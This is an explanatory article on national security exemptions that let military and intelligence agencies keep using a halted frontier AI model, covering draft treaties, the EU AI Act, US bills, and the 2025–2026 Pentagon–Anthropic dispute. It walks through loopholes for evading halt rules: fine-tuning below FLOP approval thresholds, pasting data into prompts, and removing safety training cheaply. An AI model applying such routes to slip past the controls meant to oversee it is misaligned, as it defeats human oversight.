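# National security exemptions for military and intelligence use of a halted AI model

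## What does a national security carve-out from an AI halt cover?

A national security carve-out, or exemption, lets a government's military and intelligence agencies keep using an artificial intelligence (AI) model after a halt has restricted it for everyone else. The halts discussed here apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and start when a model reaches a level of ability that its developer or a government considers dangerous. No international halt of this kind is in force, but researchers have drafted one. Members of the US Congress have written bills that would let officials order a domestic halt, and in August 2026 the developer OpenAI stopped some of its own training for two weeks. The agencies matter in all of these settings because the dangerous model still exists after a halt.

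### What a halt leaves behind

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a strength, expressed as a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. Modern models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. After training, the weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough AI chips can run the model.

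Running a trained model to get output is called inference, and it doesn't change the model's weights. A halt that covers only training therefore stops the model from being improved but leaves existing copies usable. Someone could still use one to break into computer networks as well as they could before the halt.

Post-training, the further training of an existing model, falls between training a new model and running an old one. It includes fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training on a smaller, specialized set of data, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever earned a good score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. Extra computing power at the time of use complicates any halt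 because it requires no training. An agency with a large data center could let a model work longer on each problem and get better answers without changing its weights.

Deployment means making a model available to others. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and provide access over the internet, which lets it cut a customer off. It can also hand over the weights. A customer that runs its own copy, for example on a classified network with no outside connection, no longer depends on the developer's continuing permission.

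Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want governments to halt development before anyone has trained a dangerous system. If a model that could cause catastrophic harm through inference already exists, they write, governments must control inference as well as training, which would take more invasive measures than those in their draft. A halt that begins only when a model crosses a danger threshold starts in this situation. The dispute over carve-outs is mostly about who may run, and perhaps retrain, a model already judged too dangerous for general use.

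### Who can grant an exemption

The answer depends on who imposed the halt.

A company can choose to pause its own AI work. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. Besides a measured capability like this, a halt can be triggered by an accident or by the amount of computing used in a training run. OpenAI's own policy document had committed it to pausing at the "critical" threshold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Eleven days after the announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still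 on hold. Astra could still run, with extra monitoring whenever it had access to tools. In a pause like this, the company writes the rule and can waive it. It can give an agency access by contract, and the pause itself does not require it to tell the public.

A domestic legal order moves that power to the state, so a government decides whether to bind its own agencies. Under the *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The order could be limited to particular persons or purposes, and the Secretary could later lift it in part. The Secretary could therefore exempt the defense department either when drafting the order or afterwards. The legislature can also write the exemption into the statute, which leaves the official no choice.

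Under an international halt, a government cannot exempt its own agencies unilaterally without violating or leaving the agreement. It must secure the exemption during the negotiations or get it later from the treaty's institutions. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a technical body could authorize carve-outs from the training limits for activities it considers safe, and either the United States or China could veto them.

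A carve-out lets a state remain a member in good standing while part of its government does what the agreement forbids others to do. This differs from other ways of loosening such an agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys several, including raising the ceiling on training for all parties, letting the agreement expire on a fixed date, and allowing a state to withdraw after notice, for which Finke suggests four months. A higher ceiling benefits every party, while withdrawal restores one state's full freedom but requires it to leave publicly.

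An agency could need consent at all three levels. A treaty exemption does not oblige a company to supply the model, and an order from the Commerce Secretary permitting its use does not release the United States from a treaty.

### Four questions that define a carve-out

Two provisions called "national security exemptions" may have little in common. To know what one permits, a reader has to find out who may use the model, for what purposes, whether they may change it, and who checks their use.

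It is often hard to determine who a carve-out covers. It may be limited to named agencies, or it may cover anyone who serves a stated purpose, in which case a private contractor qualifies as readily as an army. It may or may not extend to allied governments.

A carve-out can distinguish uses by purpose, such as defending a network or attacking one. The distinction is hard to draw in software because both tasks begin with searching for a flaw.

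Whether a carve-out lets agencies modify a halted model deserves more attention, because the training that teaches models to refuse certain requests is easy to weaken. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites one group of researchers who found that fine-tuning weakens safety behavior even when the new data are harmless, and another that removed the safety training from a large open model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for less than $200 of computing. An agency that fine-tunes a model for clerical work may therefore end up with one that refuses less. The developer's tests from before the halt would have been run on the old weights, so they may not show how the modified model behaves.

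The agency's own inspectors, courts, legislators, the developer or foreign officials could check compliance. Scher and colleagues judge it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, so rules about what a model may be used for are the hardest to check from outside.

### Four forms, and one agency's requests

Drafters can free military and intelligence agencies from an AI halt in four ways. They can exclude national security from the whole instrument, as Article 2 of the EU AI Act does for systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. They can keep the agencies under the rules but exempt a list of uses. They can set up an authority that grants waivers case by case. Or they can write rules that bind only other parties, without mentioning the agencies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill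 Switch Act* (2026), for example, covers commercial operators with at least $500 million in revenue from the technology and does not mention military or intelligence users.

A hypothetical case shows how much these forms differ. A developer finds that its new model can discover unknown flaws in well-defended software. A halt then bars all further training and any deployment of the model. An intelligence agency makes four requests. It wants to use the model to find flaws in its own networks, to summarize intercepted messages, and to attack a foreign network, and it wants to fine-tune the model on classified data. Suppose that any list of exempt uses names network defense and intelligence analysis. The waiver decisions below are also hypothetical, and a different authority might decide otherwise.

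| Form of carve-out | Find flaws in own networks | Summarize intercepts | Attack a foreign network | Fine-tune on classified data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of national security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Listed uses | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Case-by-case waiver | Yes, for 90 days | Yes, with a log of every query | No | Not before tests of the new version |
| Silence, where the text binds only developers | Only on its own copy | Only on its own copy | Only on its own copy | Only on its own copy |

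Under the exclusion, the instrument neither restricts national security activities nor gives its inspectors authority over them, so any supervision has to come from other law. The scope of the exclusion is still open to argument. For example, if the agency's networks also carry a civilian tax office's traffic, the search for flaws may not be exclusively a matter of national security. According to an analysis of the EU exclusion on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, national security is difficult to distinguish from public security in practice. The agency would have good reason to read the term "national security" broadly.

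A list is much stricter on paper, but agencies can get around it if it governs only what people ask of the model and not what they do with the answers. Suppose the model finds a flaw in the agency's own routers, and the foreign network uses the same routers. The agency has now obtained, through a permitted use, most of what it needed for the forbidden one. A ban on fine-tuning has a similar gap. The agency may not train the model on its classified files, but it can paste them into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers, without changing any weights. Scher and colleagues expressly exclude prompting from their definition of the methods used to create frontier models. Prompting won't give the agency everything that fine-tuning would, but it may well be enough for summarizing intercepts.

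Waivers are attractive because all four defining questions can be answered afresh for each request, but much depends on the procedure. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer may apply to have an order lifted in whole or in part, and the Secretary has 14 days to reply. The agency would have to act through the company or persuade the Secretary directly, and 14 days is a long time if someone is already inside its network. The problem is worse at the international level, where the agency would have to describe the attack to a body in which the target or one of its allies may hold a veto, so no agency would request that waiver. Rivals in a shared waiver system would probably apply only for uses they don't mind disclosing, and would either give up the others or pursue them without asking.

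If the text of a halt doesn't mention national security, its effect on an agency depends on where the model's weights are. If the agency reaches the model through the developer's servers, an order to the developer to stop inference ends all four activities at once, however urgent they are. If the agency runs its own copy, an order that binds only developers leaves it free to continue all four, including the fine-tuning. Nobody decided to give the agency this freedom; it has it because it held a copy on the day of the order. Silence exempts the agency only if the text binds somebody else. In a treaty under which each state promises that neither it nor anyone in its jurisdiction will train above a certain limit, the promise covers the state's military and intelligence agencies even if the text doesn't mention them.

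Numerical limits can create a silence of their own. The draft by Scher and colleagues measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that a training run takes. It bans post-training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP, requires approval for runs above 10²², and leaves smaller ones alone. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP for each weight and each token, a token being a word or part of one. Fine-tuning a model of a trillion weights on a billion tokens, roughly 750 million words of classified text, would then come to

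6 × 10¹² × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²¹ FLOP,

which is below the line for approval. Under limits like these, the agency in the example could fine-tune its copy of the model without any carve-out at all.

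## What do halt proposals and AI laws say about military use?

Most proposals for an AI halt do not mention armed forces or intelligence agencies. European lawmakers have expressly excluded both from their rules. The form of the exemption matters, and so does whether a text restricts training models or using them, because an agency that only wants to run a halted model needs no exemption from a ban on training.

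### A moratorium with no exceptions

In March 2023 an open letter asked all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In TIME, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with "no exceptions, including for governments or militaries."

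Yudkowsky's stated reason is diplomatic. If the United States goes first, China needs to see that it isn't seeking an advantage, and letting the Pentagon keep training would look like seeking one. The rule also follows from his view that a smarter-than-human AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever builds it. He therefore has no reason to trust a military training run more than a commercial one. The only exception he would consider is for systems trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet, and he would drop even that if it complicated matters.

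Yudkowsky's plan would use armed forces to enforce the halt. He wants governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, even in a nuclear-armed country that never joined the agreement. He later added that he was not proposing the first use of nuclear weapons and did not expect anyone to adopt the policy.

Yudkowsky's moratorium applies to training, and he did not ask anyone to delete existing models. He would also shut down the large clusters of AI chips, which would leave little hardware for running a frontier model at scale, but an army with its own copy could keep using it on a few machines without breaking the rule. This gap hardly mattered in 2023, when the danger he had in mind lay in models that nobody had trained yet, but it matters a great deal if a halt begins because a finished model turns out to be dangerous.

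### What the MIRI draft would let an army do

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published at MIRI in November 2025 bans large training runs by any party, but Article IV, paragraph 4 lets the agreement's technical body authorize "specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General deems safe. A carve-out can permit a run above the general ceiling or create a presumption of approval for a medium-sized one.

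Military work isn't among the examples, but "other activities" is open-ended, so a defense ministry could apply. It would have to convince the Director-General, whom the United States and China appoint jointly, that its project is safe, and either government could still veto the carve-out. A model for planning the evacuation of wounded soldiers might be approved, but one trained to break into networks almost certainly would not be.

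Whether an applicant gets an exemption depends heavily on who decides. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the decision to a council of fifteen states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. An exemption needs a two-thirds majority, so ten states could grant one to the United States over China's objection, or to China over the United States' objection.

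The two versions also differ in how much a military applicant would have to reveal. Both require a state to report medium-sized training runs in advance, submit the training code and give international officials supervised access to the data. In the book's version, the international agency keeps what it learns confidential unless it finds a violation, and a run counts as approved if the agency neither replies nor asks for more time within 30 days. Scher and colleagues require written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and the technical body shares information about declared runs with both governments. They say the access rules should protect classified data, among other material. Even so, the US National Security Agency seems very unlikely to carry out a large fine-tuning run on intercepted Chinese messages with a Chinese inspector in the building.

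Running an existing model requires no waiver under the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft's ceiling by mid-2025. Many of those developers have released the weights openly, so no treaty could stop people from using the models, and the draft aims only to prevent large modifications. Most AI chips would sit in monitored data centers, where the commentary lists "running old models" as a permitted activity. It does not restrict who runs them or why, so militaries may run them on the same terms as civilian users.

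Suppose this agreement were in force and inspectors monitoring an approved training run found that the model had learned to break into well-defended networks. Article IV allows the technical body to pause the run until the body considers it safe to proceed. But the article doesn't provide for sealing the weights saved so far, so an army that held a copy could run it. Article I forbids every party to deploy artificial superintelligence, but the draft defines this as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and a very good hacking model falls well short of that. The army could not retrain the model on a large scale or use it for research toward superintelligence, but neither article would stop it from using the model to attack a power grid.

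Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inference would need controls if a model were this dangerous to use or could automate a substantial part of AI development. They have not drafted those controls, and whoever does will have to decide whether they apply to militaries. The permission for old models is a poor precedent for a military exemption, since it is meant to preserve access to AI that is already in use and reasonably safe.

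The draft makes a concession to national security in its inspection rules, which allow sensitive facilities to have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. This changes how other states check compliance but not the limits on training.

### Proposals that do not mention armed forces

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants all UN member states to sign a treaty creating an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would approve large training runs and deployments, and states would allow a model to be deployed only once it had no dangerous capabilities. The proposal does not mention military or intelligence use. Read literally, its rule would bar everyone from using a halted model, including armed forces and intelligence agencies, because the model's dangerous capabilities are the reason for the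 halt. PauseAI's proposal is therefore stricter about existing models than Yudkowsky's moratorium, although only Yudkowsky named the military.

The proposal is only an outline and doesn't define deployment. An intelligence agency that runs a model on its own servers for its own analysts could claim that it hasn't deployed the model. PauseAI also urges individual countries to act without waiting for a treaty, and singles out the United States and California. A California law could bind the AI companies based there, but a state cannot regulate the Pentagon without the federal government's consent.

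"Pacing the Frontier," the open letter of July 28, 2026, is much more cautious. The blogger Mowshowitz reprinted the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counted 1,224 signers from frontier AI companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives also signed. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The letter does not call for a slowdown now or mention military or government use of models. We can infer little from that omission. Mowshowitz thinks the letter was about as explicit as it could be without losing signers, and a sentence about the Pentagon would have given them something else to disagree about.

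In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, suggested a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI development. It offered few specifics but cited the agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In the best known of these agreements, from 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of their own missiles. An AI agreement that followed it closely would begin with the armed forces. Anthropic seems to have intended something different, because it named the leading AI labs as the participants. They would need a credible way to show that they had stopped.

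In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the signers called on all frontier labs to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. A defense ministry would not be a party to such a framework. Unless the labs agreed on a rule about government customers, each company could decide for itself whether to supply a ministry with a model it had held back from the public. The signers say they do not see the framework as a replacement for government action.

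### Amodei's power to block a model

In the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first (Amodei, 2026). He instead proposed legislation to limit frontier AI through risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

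The speed limit applies to models that already exist. A developer would have to wait before using a new frontier model to build the next one. The proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. During that time an agency could presumably use the new model for intelligence analysis or hacking, since the wait is aimed at AI research. None of the five elements, as Amodei names them, concerns which customers may have a model.

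Amodei had discussed government use in more detail in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to airplanes, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would test each model above a computing threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model's deployment if the risks were unacceptable. The essay contains no exemption for defense or intelligence agencies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's accompanying legislative framework, sets out requirements for "frontier developers," so the duties fall on those who build models.

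Later in the June essay, Amodei urges democracies to form a coalition and secure enough AI-led cyberdefense, AI-powered drones and "classified AI compute" for their common defense. This fits his testing rules as long as the armies use models that have passed. The two conflict if a government blocks a model because of its hacking ability and its own cyber command then asks for it. Amodei doesn't say whether the block should still apply. The government would hold the power to block and would probably also decide whether supplying its own agencies counts as deployment, so in practice it could exempt itself.

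Amodei would limit the state by banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and letting a court or a legal review panel switch such weapons off. He also expects that tougher regulation may become necessary if AI comes to resemble weaponizable nuclear material. These proposals leave open whether an agency may use a model that has failed its tests.

Amodei and Yudkowsky disagree about the aims of AI policy as well as the wording of an exemption. Yudkowsky wants China to see that the United States seeks no advantage from AI, while Amodei wants democracies to have the advantage and use it to contain repressive governments. In Amodei's view, a rule that took the best models away from democratic armies would defeat much of the purpose of having that advantage.

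### The European exclusions

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains the broadest form of exemption. Article 2(3) excludes any AI system used "with or without modification exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes." The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities."

The exclusion applies "with or without modification", so an agency can fine-tune a system and still be exempt. It also covers any type of entity, including private contractors. The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. Under the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, a system with both military and civilian purposes stays under the rules. A military system comes under them as soon as someone uses it for law enforcement or another civilian purpose, even temporarily.

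The EU AI Act gives the European Commission a power that could produce something similar to a halt. The Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, and may fine a provider that doesn't comply. An army running its own copy for purely military purposes would be outside the Act and could keep using the model. The position of an army that relied on the provider's servers would be less clear, because Article 2(3) excludes AI *systems*, while the power to withdraw concerns *models*, and a frontier model normally has civilian customers too. The Commission could therefore argue that the provider is still bound. The army's government could reply that, also under Article 2(3), the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security.

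Civil society groups campaigned against the exclusion while the Act was being negotiated. They feared that a government could escape the rules on surveillance by invoking national security, which the Act doesn't define. The exclusion may also be wider than the EU's treaties required. In a 2020 case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, the EU's Court of Justice held that a national measure does not escape EU law merely because it is meant to protect national security. Defenders of the exclusion can reply that the treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. That reply is stronger for weapons than for surveillance, where an intelligence service and the police may want the same system.

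The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first to sign. Under Article 3, a state "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the state's democratic institutions. The article excludes defense without any such condition: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

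The difference matters for halts because Article 16 requires each state to assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. States don't have to make that assessment for their armed forces, and each may choose not to make it for its intelligence services. Civil society groups had asked the negotiators to reject blanket exemptions of this kind. The condition on national security activities partly addresses their complaint, but it is hard to enforce because a state that doesn't apply the convention to its intelligence services will have little to report about them to the other parties.

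### Two bills in the US House of Representatives

The two House bills that would let officials order a halt take other approaches. The AI Kill Switch Act does not mention military or intelligence users, and it would affect the Pentagon only where the Pentagon depends on a large commercial operator's servers.

The FRONTIER Act leaves exemptions to the Secretary of Commerce, who might suspend a model for everyone except the Pentagon, or for every purpose except network defense. If the Pentagon objected to an order, the president could settle the matter, since the secretaries of commerce and defense both answer to him. An exemption under this bill would depend on the administration in office, whereas changing the European exclusions would require amending the EU AI Act or the convention.

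None of the provisions described here lists permitted military uses, though a list would be the clearest way to tell an agency what it may do with a halted model.

| Instrument | Form of carve-out for military and intelligence use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's moratorium in TIME | None; the training ban expressly covers governments and militaries | Proposal, March 2023 |
| Treaty proposal by PauseAI | Silence, in a rule that applies to everyone | Proposal, version of October 2024 |
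| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | Case-by-case waiver for training, by two-thirds vote | Researchers' draft, 2025 |
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | Case-by-case waiver for training, with US and Chinese vetoes; running old models needs no waiver | Researchers' draft, November 2025 |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Silence; the letter restricts nothing yet | Open letter, July 2026 |
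| Legislative outline by Amodei | No exemption among its five named elements | Proposal, November 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Exclusion of exclusively military, defense or national security use | In force since August 2024 |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3 | Exclusion of defense; optional and conditional exclusion of national security | Open for signature since September 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Silence, in a text that binds only large commercial operators | House bill, 2026 |
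| FRONTIER Act | Case-by-case waiver by the Secretary of Commerce | House bill, July 2026 |

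## What did the 2025 defense contracts commit AI developers to?

No halt law yet governs the Pentagon's use of AI, so its access to a halted model would depend mostly on its agreements with developers. In mid-2025 it made agreements with four developers to build prototypes, and the published terms do not mention a halt. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over a related question, whether a developer may limit what the military does with a model it has already supplied. Two federal courts have since reviewed the Pentagon's response and reached opposite results.

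### Four agreements with ceilings of $200 million

OpenAI's agreement came first, on June 16, 2025. The Pentagon's award notice, which appears in HigherGov's contract database entry *HQ08832590012*, describes a $200 million prototype "other transaction agreement." Congress lets the Pentagon use this type of agreement to buy research and prototypes without following most procurement rules. OpenAI agreed to develop AI prototypes for both warfighting and "enterprise" work, which means running the department's offices. The company's examples included analyzing acquisition data and supporting cyber defense, according to GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*.

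On July 14 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI's listing presumably refers to its June agreement. The companies were to develop agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself, for warfighting, intelligence and business systems. Kelly (2025), a vice president at Google Public Sector, confirmed the $200 million ceiling in the company's announcement.

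A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement. The government commits to pay only when it "obligates" funds. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon obligated just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing, about 1 percent of the ceiling. The HigherGov entry, last modified in March 2026, still shows about $2 million, although the end date has moved from June 2026 to June 2027. The July announcement doesn't give the amounts obligated to the other companies, so the headline total of $800 million is a poor guide to what the Pentagon has paid.

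The announcement also omits the terms that would matter most in a halt, such as whether a developer may withdraw a model and who keeps the weights if it does. The agreements may well contain them, but most of what the public knows about military use of these models comes from later lawsuits.

### How a model gets onto a classified network

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued in August 2026 by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of a classified deployment. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence about how the process works.

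Anthropic first needed a security clearance, which the Pentagon's security agency granted at the Top Secret level after vetting the company for 18 months. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies then test the model's security and its answers to realistic prompts, while Anthropic only responds to feedback and requests. Once the model is in use, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or see the prompts.

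The Pentagon, a contractor or a cloud company therefore holds the working copy of the weights. Lin's order leaves open whether the Pentagon could move the weights elsewhere if the company hosting them refused to continue. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, because it can't patch a model the way a software firm patches a program. The replacement goes through the tests again, and the Pentagon decides when to install it.

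Anthropic can restrict a model through training before delivery, and those restrictions stay in the weights. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to help the agency work around the refusals. After delivery the company has much less influence. Claude Gov's monitoring software records a risk score for each prompt, but it can't block anything and Anthropic never sees the scores. By January 2026 the usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but still banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The policy is only a contractual promise, and Anthropic might never find out if an agency broke it.

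### The demand for all lawful uses

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to lift the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law was not written to address the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible.

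Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, recalled that Anthropic offered in December to let officials call in real time to ask for an exception. Michael objected that these case-by-case waivers would give a private company a role in approving operations. He was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic "would cause their software to stop working." Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

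On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused and cut it off from the department and its partners, or said he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the president direct private industry to fill orders for national defense. Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26, and Hegseth chose the designation.

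On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave users such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during that time. Hegseth also barred all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, though government lawyers later conceded that he had no statutory basis for the order.

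The formal designation followed on March 3. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, but they never signed one. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, far more than its 2025 award. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon had moved 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. Officials expected to move the rest by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), and were introducing other frontier models tuned for military use.

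### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified networks on the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. It published the main clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes," but the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. An amendment announced on March 2 forbids intentional use for domestic surveillance of Americans. The department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use the system.

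The weapons clause adds little to existing rules, although OpenAI says the February 2026 versions will still apply under the contract if the government later loosens them. The company relies more on how it supplies the model. It provides access only through the cloud, runs its own "safety stack" of filters and other safeguards around the model, and assigns security-cleared employees to the work. OpenAI can update the filters while the model is in use, whereas Anthropic cannot change a Claude Gov model once it is deployed.

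OpenAI argues that this makes its limits easier to enforce than Anthropic's. Amodei reportedly called the safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement from the extracts OpenAI has released. It's also unclear who physically holds the weights, since a cloud deployment doesn't have to run in OpenAI's own data centers. A news report carried by LexisNexis describes a partnership with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, as part of OpenAI's move into government and defense work.

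### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company sued in two courts on March 9. Judge Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26. In April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict." The final rulings came within a month of each other.

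| | Northern District of California, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the statute covers | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by any person so as to deny its function |
| Openly stated contract limits | Not a supply-chain risk | Can be a supply-chain risk, whatever the motive |
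| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute, so the rulings are compatible on what each law means. But they conflict on the Pentagon's motive, which determines whether it violated Anthropic's freedom of speech.

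The Pentagon's account of the danger changed during the litigation. In mid-March, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in future updates, and government lawyers eventually conceded that access to deployed models was not the department's real concern. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the risk from updates was enough. The judges reasoned that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and that Anthropic shapes each new version through training.

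On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse wrote, and the September ruling stands in the meantime.

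### What Memorandum 11 requires

On June 5, 2026, while both cases were pending, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It requires defense and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay."

Section 2(c) is the most relevant to a halt. It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means," that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which military missions depend. A company must also be unable to change the system materially without the government's knowledge and approval. Because the rule concerns what a company is able to do, a promise not to use an off switch might not satisfy it, though the reference to contractual clauses suggests that a promise would sometimes be enough.

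As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have repeatedly acted against these policies. They may grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. Breaking Defense noted that such a waiver was available for Anthropic's Mythos model, which the NSA was using. The president also gave agencies 90 days to revise the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and 120 days to speed up the purchase of models from several vendors. A classified annex was due within 90 days.

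These are orders to agencies, so they affect a vendor only through the contracts that an agency offers, changes or ends. Section 2(c) is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's February agreement, because a company that runs the filters in front of a model can presumably use them to block the model. The Pentagon may regard that control as approved in advance, or the parties may have changed the arrangement. OpenAI's published account predates the memorandum, so it doesn't address this conflict.

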